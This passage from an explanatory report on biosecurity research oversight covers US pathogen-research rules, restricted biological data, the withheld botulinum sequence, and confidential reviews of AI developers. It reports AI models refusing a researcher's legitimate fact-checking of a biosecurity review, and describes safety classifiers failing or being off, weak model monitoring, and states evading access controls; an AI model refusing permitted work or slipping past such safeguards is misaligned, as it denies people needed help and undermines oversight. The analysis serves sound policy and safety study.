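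In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that extended special review to more experiments, though it was narrower than a version suggested the year before, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the rules, gave the new ones an A minus. But he was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky work, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Without it, the public would have had little way to judge whether reviewers were too lenient or too strict.

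The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. Reason (2025) reports that the order cut off funding for such experiments in "countries of concern" such as China and told the health department to suspend ongoing ones until a permanent policy was ready. An NIH notice quoted by the University of Maine applied the suspension even to collaborations that NIH did not fund.

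Several experts thought the order's wording was so vague that it could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. They may have been right, since US agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of the sudden catastrophe the order was meant to prevent.

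### The July 2026 policy

The permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread, or resistant to vaccines or treatments. Estimating harm requires information about these same properties, and the government will no longer fund most of the experiments that would measure them most directly.

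An experiment falls under the ban only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", which under the policy "could include an information hazard". An experiment could therefore lose its funding because of what people might learn from it, even if the laboratory were perfectly secure. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's aims.

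Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal might produce a barred outcome. If it might, a new review body decides whether to recommend the project, normally within 90 days. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project poses no such risk. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a barred result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The rules for publication are much looser, and are mostly suggestions that journals consider a stricter review.

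The review body must publish its recommendations every year, leaving out any information that could compromise security. Depending on how much it omits, the public may learn more than it would have under the 2024 policy.

The ban does not cover the development of essential vaccines and drugs, and reviewers are supposed to weigh such benefits. It is still hard to tell which work is banned, because testing whether a vaccine would work against an altered virus may require making a virus that could escape it. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down several of the listed categories of research would hamper the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch supports stricter controls, but told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too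 permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The policy's effect depends on instructions that funding agencies must write. The policy sets two different deadlines for these instructions, 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which fall in mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the 120-day deadline. NIH does not appear to have announced its requirements by early December. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their instructions and set up the review system.

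In October 2026, NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers called at odds with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The ban may prevent some accidents and keep some dangerous viruses out of the literature, but it also means that scientists may not discover a new virus until it starts infecting people.

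The prohibition mostly doesn't cover research done entirely on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the government set up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. But the policy does apply to projects that plan to make what the computer designed. A federally funded team may therefore use AI to design an altered virus but be unable to get funding to test it. This prevents a dangerous virus from being made, but it leaves everyone unsure how good the AI was.

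### Viruses missing from the training data

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and can then predict the effects of mutations or propose new sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its collaborators released one called Evo 2 in February 2025. The developers trained it on genomes from across the living world but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. When they tested Evo 2 on proteins from the excluded viruses, it did poorly, as they had intended.

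This result shows that the released model lacks an ability, but not how capable it would have been if its training data had included the missing viral genomes. It could have scored just as poorly whether it would have learned almost nothing from those genomes or a great deal. The direct way to find out is to train another copy with the genomes included, which the developers had decided not to do.

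Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so other people can train it further. If the missing data would add little to the model, excluding it loses little but also gives little protection. If the data would add a lot, the exclusion is valuable, but someone else may undo it by training the model on that data. A government cannot determine from the developers' test which of these is true.

Evaluators could use a substitute, as they do in uplift trials. Evo 2's training data included viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a synthetic virus that also infects bacteria. Such work shows that AI can design a whole functioning virus. But viruses that infect bacteria are generally much simpler to study and test than those that infect people, so an evaluator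 would again not know how well performance on the harmless task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

Evaluators also need data to test whether a model can predict how a mutation changes a virus, because they compare its predictions with laboratory measurements. If the measurements are public, developers can train models on them. If only a few approved people can see them, most outsiders cannot repeat the test. Similarly, most laboratories could not check the claim about the botulinum toxin because its discoverers withheld the sequence. If nobody made the measurements because no one would fund the experiment, even a government with full access to the model cannot run the test.

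### Grading data by hazard

Leaving data out of one model does not stop other developers from including it in theirs, so some researchers want to control the data itself. Bettelheim and Owens report that experts warn that models trained on data linking a virus's genetics to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. The experts are mainly concerned about these links, because a genome alone does not show what each part of it does.

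One proposal from 2026 would sort biological data into "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that determine how securely a laboratory must handle a microbe. Most data would stay open, and controls would be strictest for the data most likely to give a model dangerous abilities. RAND made a similar recommendation in August 2026, as described by Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. The recommendation's lead author, Steph Guerra, favours ambitious new projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists can use the "most misuse-relevant datasets". Guerra is more worried about what universities and research institutes publish than about companies, which already keep much of their biological data private.

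This is the controlled access that the advisory board asked for in 2012, and it may be more practical for data than it was for the bird flu papers, because nobody can guess thousands of laboratory measurements, whereas a skilled virologist might guess a missing method. Approved scientists could also run their programs on a secure computer without taking a copy of the data. If funders settle the rules before a project begins, nobody has to invent a system in a few weeks while journals wait to publish.

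Restrictions would mostly help with new datasets, because existing public ones have already been copied many times. Owens notes that restrictions could also slow scientific progress. The grades create an attention hazard, because an attacker could use a public list of top-grade datasets to choose which ones to steal. Graders could reduce this hazard by publishing the criteria and keeping the list private, but then scientists could not challenge a grade they thought was wrong.

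Administrators would also have to decide which applicants are legitimate. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that might support biological weapons development. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic found it difficult to determine what the users intended, and that it linked significant research efforts to states that "routinely evade our access controls". A vetting system for data would face the same states, some of which can supply an applicant with a real laboratory and a good publication record.

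Graded access, unlike exclusion, would let a government institute train one copy of a model with the restricted data and one without, compare them on a secure computer, and publish only the size of the difference. The copy trained on the restricted data would be hazardous, so the institute would need to guard or delete it. But legislators would learn how much protection the restrictions give, and could relax them for data that made no difference.

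### What outbreaks and closed laboratories can reveal

Only outbreaks show how a disease spreads through a real population, how many of those infected die, and how people respond. Covid-19 also showed how well countermeasures work against a changing virus. When the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, vaccines gave much less protection against infection than before but still prevented many severe cases. Researchers learned this within weeks because millions of people were catching the variant. Epidemiologists can publish such findings with relatively little hazard, since the pathogen is already circulating. But they can study only outbreaks that have occurred naturally or by accident.

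A closed laboratory can find out whether an existing drug or antibody still works against an altered pathogen, whether an AI-designed sequence functions, and whether one strain spreads more easily than another between animals. A government could learn from such tests that its stockpile of a drug would be useless, which is worth knowing but dangerous to publish. The tests are mostly comparisons, and they cannot show how many people each case would infect in a city. Where the law or a funder forbids an experiment, it cannot be run in secret either, so researchers can only guess at the result.

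Nobody can know in advance how fast an unreleased engineered pathogen would spread between people or what its death rate in humans would be. No ethical trial could measure either, and results from animals are an uncertain guide. Suppose a closed laboratory could establish that countermeasures would prevent exactly half of all transmission. If R, the number of people each case would otherwise infect, might be anywhere from 1.5 to 3, countermeasures would reduce it to between 0.75 and 1.5. The outbreak would die out at the lower end and infect 58% of the population at the upper end.

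## Why restricted findings are hard to replicate

Even when researchers announce the result of a hazardous experiment, other scientists may have no way to check it. Scientists can check a study by reanalysing its data, which can reveal that the researchers miscounted or misread something. They can also replicate it, or repeat the whole study, which can reveal that the result depended on luck or on one laboratory's supplies. Peer reviewers normally read the paper and judge whether its argument holds up, without reanalysing the data or replicating the study.

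Someone replicating misuse research typically needs the same materials as the original team, enough of its data to compare results, the exact AI model if the study used one, and permission. The materials might be a microbe that only registered laboratories may hold, or test questions that their owner keeps private. The data might include a genetic sequence that would help an attacker, or chat records that would identify volunteers. The developer may never have released the model, or may have replaced it since. An ethics board, funder or government may forbid a second study even though the first went ahead. Under the US policy of July 2026, for example, a scientist who doubted one of the 2011 bird flu results would probably have to repeat the experiment without federal money.

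A laboratory that lacks even one of the four often cannot do the work. If it had an independent 50% chance of getting each one, it would get all four one time in sixteen.

### A toxin with no known antidote

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case someone uses it as a weapon. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new type in more than forty years, from bacteria found in a sick baby. The team said that no available antitoxin neutralised it. Arnon asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the editors agreed. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that one of those editors could not recall an earlier case of life scientists voluntarily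 withholding findings for security reasons, although something similar had happened in cryptography in the 1980s.

Other scientists also lacked the bacterium itself. Federal officials spent more than two years asking for it, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), which draws on emails obtained under California's public records law. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and other agencies wanted to test whether the stockpiled antitoxins would work. GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) and a June 2015 CIDRAP article report what the CDC found once it had the bacterium.

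| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC first asks for the bacterium |
| May 2012 | Officials from several federal agencies meet Arnon and ask for it |
| October 2013 | The papers appear without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the bacterium |
| December 2014 | Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publish the sequence, and the CDC says the stockpiled antitoxin works |
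| June 2015 | Scientists from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their full results |

The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and the government already stocked an antitoxin that blocked it. The CDC found this out and told the public within eleven months of receiving the bacterium. If Arnon had sent it by the end of 2011, the same tests would probably have shown this in 2012, before the alarming papers came out. The refusal to share the bacterium therefore delayed the correction by at least two years, and the mistaken claim stood in public for fourteen months.

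The missing sequence caused only part of the delay, because the CDC could run its tests with the bacterium alone. But after October 2013 the sequence would have let other laboratories work on the question. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, told NPR that with the sequence his laboratory could have studied the toxin definitively. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School suspected the toxin was a hybrid of known types. Comparing its sequence with theirs would have tested that idea quickly, without anyone handling the toxin. Both scientists asked for the information and did not get it.

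The original result was not necessarily due to carelessness. Susan Maslanka, first author on the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker than the current product, though she called this a guess. If she is right, a second laboratory using the newer antitoxin would have noticed the discrepancy immediately.

Arnon's team withheld the sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work, and this excluded people who could have shown that one did. The FDA scientists published the sequence only after they knew of the CDC's early results. Any claim that a threat has no remedy can go uncorrected for too long, because it is the reason for excluding the scientists who might disprove it.

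The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. If no antitoxin had worked, publishing the sequence could have been a grave mistake. One of the journal's reviewers objected to the redaction but still thought immediate release was too risky. The reviewer suggested publishing everything a year or two later, once countermeasures existed. The California department told NPR that it did not typically deal with such discoveries and had chosen to proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat. These are good reasons to keep a sequence out of a journal, but not to withhold the bacterium from the government scientists who could test the antitoxins.

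It was also unclear who had decided on secrecy. The decision was largely Arnon's, but the department gave the public the impression that it was the government's by first telling the media that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. The department then admitted that this was wrong. Federal officials had supported publishing the discovery, and the journal's editors said they had expected Arnon to share the strain and data with reputable scientists. Arnon, who worried about hackers and public records requests, told the editors that the team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives.

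Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, reviewed the affair in a commentary that CIDRAP summarises. He praised the journal for warning of the danger while leaving out details attackers could use, but thought the California team could have shared the bacterium sooner, perhaps even before publication, and given other researchers the sequence under confidentiality agreements. Instead, government scientists had to work out the sequence again. Keim suggested that in future a third party with no stake in the research should hold such data, or that the secrecy should have an expiry date.

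### Letting an outside body hold the data

Ten years later, Microsoft and its partners set up something close to Keim's third party. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, studied weaknesses in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They delayed publication in *Science* until suppliers had widely adopted fixes, but some of the data and code could still help an attacker. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts disagreed about what to publish. Some wanted everything public so others could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint.

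The compromise was controlled access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Recipients must first sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The rules allow material to be declassified when the risk subsides, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment so the scheme would not depend on annual funding. As far as Microsoft knows, *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access to manage an information hazard.

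This fixes several problems from the toxin case. The researchers who made the discovery no longer decide alone which of their critics may examine it, and applicants know where to apply and what they must provide. The declassification provision is weaker than Keim's expiry date, though, because somebody has to decide that the risk has subsided, whereas under an expiry date the data would be released unless somebody made a case for keeping it secret.

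Microsoft says the scheme "allows replication and extension" of the work, but this describes what the rules permit, and its account gives no figures on their use. Useful figures would include how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has approved, how long applicants waited, and whether any of them has completed a replication. These figures would not help an attacker, but they would show whether the committee is turning away competent critics or whether few people think it worthwhile to apply.

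Two difficulties would remain even if IBBIS approved every serious applicant. A scientist who found an error in the restricted data might be unable to publish the evidence, depending on the non-disclosure terms. The fixes have also changed the software, so repeating the tests on current versions should give a different result even if the original study was correct. An exact replication would need the old, vulnerable versions as well as the restricted data.

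### What the transcripts revealed

A reanalysis avoids some of these problems because it needs only the original data. In Active Site's 2025 trial, novices with AI did not complete the core laboratory tasks more often than novices with only the internet. Some readers took this as confirmation that biology depends on practical skill, which people learn by doing and a chatbot can't convey. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that used the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to look for the reason.

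They concentrated on the DNA-assembly task. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for it, and the original study coded 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded, so if 56 began with the right materials, 44 of them must have failed later, apparently during the lab work.

But the original study counted a request as correct if it included the right materials, and many participants had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded every participant by what they used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong materials, including the four the original study had already counted as wrong. Another four had the right materials but a method that could not work. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

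The recoding changes the explanation for most of the failures. Under the original coding, four of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed appeared to have failed because of a wrong choice, and the other 44 for some later reason. After the recoding, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable plan they could not carry out. The success rate among people with a workable plan rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

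The models were responsible for at least some of the bad plans, because the transcripts show that they often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues reported this in the original paper, but nobody could tell from the published coding how much it mattered. Even with the new coding, lack of practical skill could still have mattered because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose well may also have been more careful in general, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for the rest. These numbers cover only the people with AI, so they do not show how often the internet group made the same mistakes.

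The distinction matters for predicting what newer models can do. People will need practical skill for as long as they do the work by hand, but a developer can correct a model's mistakes in the next release. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team found, and they respond better to badly written questions. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed this task instead of 12. That assumption is generous, but the calculation suggests that the trial may underestimate what novices could do with current models.

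Few people could have carried out this reanalysis. Hong and colleagues were open about their methods, but their statements on data and code do not list the transcripts or notebooks among the public material. In their acknowledgements, they thank one of the reanalysis's four authors for help with the trial's design and operation, and another for comments on the manuscript. The two still published an awkward finding, but a reader who had the same suspicion and only the paper could not have tested it. The correction came almost nine months after the paper and more than a year after the trial ended.

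Restricting transcripts is reasonable because they can reveal who the participants were and, since the models ran without their usual filters, a few answers might be hazardous even though the tasks were harmless. These reasons don't apply to the numbers behind the recoding. A table could have listed, for each anonymous participant, whether the materials requested and the materials used were correct, without naming any materials. Anyone who checked it would have seen the discrepancy.

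### Models that are missing or refuse

Repeating the trial exactly would be harder than reanalysing it, because the AI models changed during it. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, and Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August 2025. A new team would have to persuade the same companies to provide the same versions without filters, and some may no longer be available because companies regularly retire old models. If the team used current models instead and found more uplift, it could not tell whether the models had improved or the first result had been too low. To find out, it would have to give some participants the 2025 models, which would be possible only if the developers had kept them.

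Developers also test versions that they never release. For example, OpenAI gave two experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 without its usual refusals. An outsider has only the public version, and its refusals can make a replication useless. If a test has 300 questions and the public model refuses 90% of them, the outsider is left with 30 answers, and the margin of error on a score near 50% grows from about 6 percentage points to about 18. Those 30 questions are also probably not typical of the whole test, because a model is most likely to refuse the questions that matter most for misuse.

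Open-weight models avoid this problem, since anyone can store an exact copy and rerun a test years later. But attackers can get the same copy, so releasing the weights of a developer's most dangerous models would also make them easy to misuse.

Refusals by AI models can hinder even people who only want to check published work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes preparing a long review of whether biosecurity tests are good evidence of real danger. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence research. For an early draft, Turner gave a large group of Claude agents the manuscript and a library of the cited papers, and asked them to check every statement and statistic. This worked well at first, but then nearly every model Turner tried began to refuse because the review discussed topics such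 as safeguards and ways of evading them. Turner eventually gave up and reread everything by hand, and admits that mistakes may remain.

This is one person's experience, told in a footnote without any count of the refusals, so it can't show how common the problem is. The refusals were understandable, because a model cannot easily distinguish a scholar checking a review from someone collecting the same papers for an attack, and Esvelt's worry about gathering scattered details in one place applies to such a collection. But refusals like these make a review harder to check without preventing its publication. As scientists in other fields use AI for more of their checking, misuse researchers may have fewer of their errors caught.

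Verified access could help with replication. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its main models for legitimate biology by describing themselves and their intended work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access for specialised biological tools. *BioTIER* proposes opening some sensitive material to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. For the most dangerous category, it proposes that models refuse everyone except researchers checking that developers have removed the material from the training data.

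They also list obstacles: users can share or fake credentials, institutions differ in how well they supervise staff, and proof of identity is not proof of good intent. In July 2026 they judged that nobody had systematically deployed such verification for AI biosecurity. A scheme for organisations may exclude independent critics, who have no institution to vouch for them. It also lets the developer decide who may study its models, including whether to give access to people who want to show that its safety claims are wrong. Arnon had similar control over the toxin. An outside body like IBBIS could decide instead, though the developer would still have to supply the model.

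### What a small group of checkers misses

Restricting a finding reduces the number of people who check it, but those who remain may be able to look more closely. If each of n checkers has an independent chance p of spotting a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula used for the unilateralist's curse. Restriction therefore makes the flaw more likely to be caught only if closer checking raises p enough to make up for the smaller n.

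The chances in this table are invented.

| Checkers | Chance that each spots the flaw | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 27% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 3 with deeper access | 40% | 78% |
| 3 with deeper access and 27 who see a redacted version | 40% for the three, 3% for the others | 91% |

If each checker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, cutting the number of checkers from 30 to three means the flaw survives nearly three times out of four. Deeper access that raises each person's chance to 40% recovers most of the lost accuracy, making the three about as likely to find the flaw as 15 people with a 10% chance each. To match all 30, each of the three would need a chance of about 65%, which would be hard to reach for someone examining a large study in their spare time.

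The last row suggests that researchers should publish a redacted version even when a few people can see everything. Each of the 27 outsiders has little chance of spotting the flaw, but together they reduce the chance that everyone misses it from 22% to 9%. They can do this only if the redacted version contains something they can test. Johnson and Rummel both questioned whether the toxin in the botulinum papers was a new type, but without the sequence or the bacterium they had almost no chance of proving that it wasn't, and thirty more experts in the same position would not have helped.

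The flaw in the Active Site coding was hard to see from the paper, which reported that 56 people had requested the correct materials, a number that didn't look wrong. A few people with the notebooks had a far better chance of catching the mistake than a large audience with only the paper.

Small groups have another weakness, which the formula omits because it assumes that checkers succeed or fail independently. Three people who trained in the same field and know the original team may share its assumptions. Suppose that all three would always miss the same third of flaws, and that each spots 60% of the rest. Each still finds 40% of flaws overall, as in the table, but the chance that at least one of them spots a given flaw drops from 78% to 62%. Adding a fourth similar person raises it only to 65%, and no number of similar people can raise it above 67%. Someone from another field, such as a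 statistician who has never worked in biosecurity, might add more even with a lower chance of success, because that person could notice a flaw the other three would never see.

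## What confidential reviewers can and cannot check for the public

AI developers increasingly let a few outside specialists see evidence that the public can't. A confidential reviewer reads unpublished material or tests an unreleased model, then publishes a judgement called an attestation. Under the STREAM checklist, developers can rely on attestations for details too sensitive to publish. The value of an attestation depends on what the reviewer could examine and who had final control over the published text.

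### A weakness corrected before release

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a confidential review that dealt directly with biological misuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, including some without the public version's safeguards. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
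|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | SecureBio gives OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI provides updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its findings |

OpenAI trains GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that block them. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests, although earlier pre-release models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this privately, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards blocked the requests throughout, so the weakness mattered only if the classifiers failed or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer.

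This resembles the usual practice with software flaws, because the developer could fix the problem within days, and once it was fixed the news was of little use to an attacker. The public learned what kind of safeguard had failed, when the reviewer found the failure, and whether the fix worked.

The fix is harder to judge because SecureBio's summary describes a retest on the same requests that had exposed the problem. A developer that knows which test its model failed can train the model to pass that test without making it refuse other similar requests. A retest on requests that OpenAI had never seen would be a stronger check. SecureBio also had only a week between receiving the updated versions and delivering its final report.

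### Eleven months without filters

A reviewer who tests a model before release learns little about how the developer runs it afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

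Ordinary outside testing could not have revealed the fault, because the classifiers were working for public users. The contractors could have seen the model answer a dangerous question, but they had no particular reason to know that a filter should have stopped it. Anthropic's staff would also have had difficulty noticing the fault, because the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

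Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. According to The Next Web, staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety-testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the fault was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

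That conclusion is plausible, but a confidential reviewer could test it further. The figures imply that 378 flagged transcripts came from safety testing. If 35 of them had been cause for concern, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all 35 about one time in twenty. Reading the other 348 would show whether any were cause for concern, and might take a small team a few days. The larger uncertainty is about the transcripts that the scan did not flag. A reviewer could insert some known dangerous conversations and count how many the scan caught. If it caught 80%, it probably missed about one in five similar conversations in the original transcripts. The reviewer could publish that figure without describing any of the conversations.

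Whether a reviewer would have discovered the fault depends on what they had access to. Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A reviewer who read even the full text of that report would have found a coherent argument that didn't mention the platforms. A reviewer with access to the company's systems could have tested every route by which people reach the models, by sending a harmless message that the classifiers were set to block. But this works only if the list of routes is complete, and a company may leave out a route it has forgotten.

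Anthropic has since corrected its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also said that finding the fault made it think other similar faults were more likely. The Next Web reports a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors got unauthorised access to models. Anthropic learned of the second failure from an outside tip. It deserves credit for disclosing both, since no law or reviewer appears to have forced it to. But the public knows about the first fault only because Anthropic found it and chose to report it.

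### When the company edits the review

METR reviewed two other chapters of the August *Risk Report*, one on misalignment (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) and one on the use of AI to automate AI research. Neither review covers misuse or the chapter in which Anthropic disclosed the classifier fault. The main redactions are for commercial secrecy. The reviews are useful here because METR was unusually clear about what Anthropic let it see and publish.

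The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none altered a conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues, reviewing for METR, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even though the overall rating was probably right. The best a confidential reviewer can do for the public is to pass on such a correction without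 printing the examples, as METR's review did.

The November review came out of a much deeper investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's reviewers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

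METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. According to a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential material might speed up its rivals.

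Anthropic removed nothing from the October review but much of the best evidence from the November one. The reviewers had one document in October, while in November they had interviews and internal data, so their review contained far more that Anthropic wanted to keep from rivals. The removals therefore don't show that the company had become more secretive. Deeper access may make a verdict better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

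METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A reader can reasonably take a reviewer's word for a simple fact, such as whether a classifier was running. Trusting a reviewer's conclusion from ambiguous evidence is riskier, because equally competent reviewers might disagree.

Redaction can also mislead when every published sentence is true. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two, although Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and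 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording could describe 1.2 as well as 1.97. Similarly, a statement that AI gave novices no significant uplift in a misuse study could describe a precise trial or a very small one. A reviewer can insist that the public report include a range even if the data behind it must stay private.

A reviewer may also find ordinary errors. In an earlier review, which covered the February report's chapter on automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including the results of its own tests. The public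 thus learned that the conclusion was probably right but the argument for it was inadequate, which a simple endorsement would have hidden.

### Parliament asks for the full text

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's November study. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

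The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but arguing that this did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, and thought the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety.

Byrne's argument is strong because Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the text is about rivals, and legislators do not build AI models. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, since a committee has many members and staff, but it could reduce that risk by letting a few of them read the text in a secure room. Commons committees have a formal power to demand papers, though they might struggle to enforce it against a foreign company.

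The committee might learn less from the text than it hopes. If the specialists who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, members of parliament would need help from them or from others with similar knowledge. The committee could still check whether the redactions matched the reason Anthropic gave for them, which at present only Anthropic and METR can do. That check takes less expertise than estimating the speed of AI research.

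The same request would be harder to grant for evidence about misuse. A committee could leak hazardous details as easily as commercial ones, with worse consequences, and would rarely need them. It could instead ask for a test's design, the success rates and the reviewer's reasons, and leave the test's contents to people with the right training.

### What the law lets developers remove

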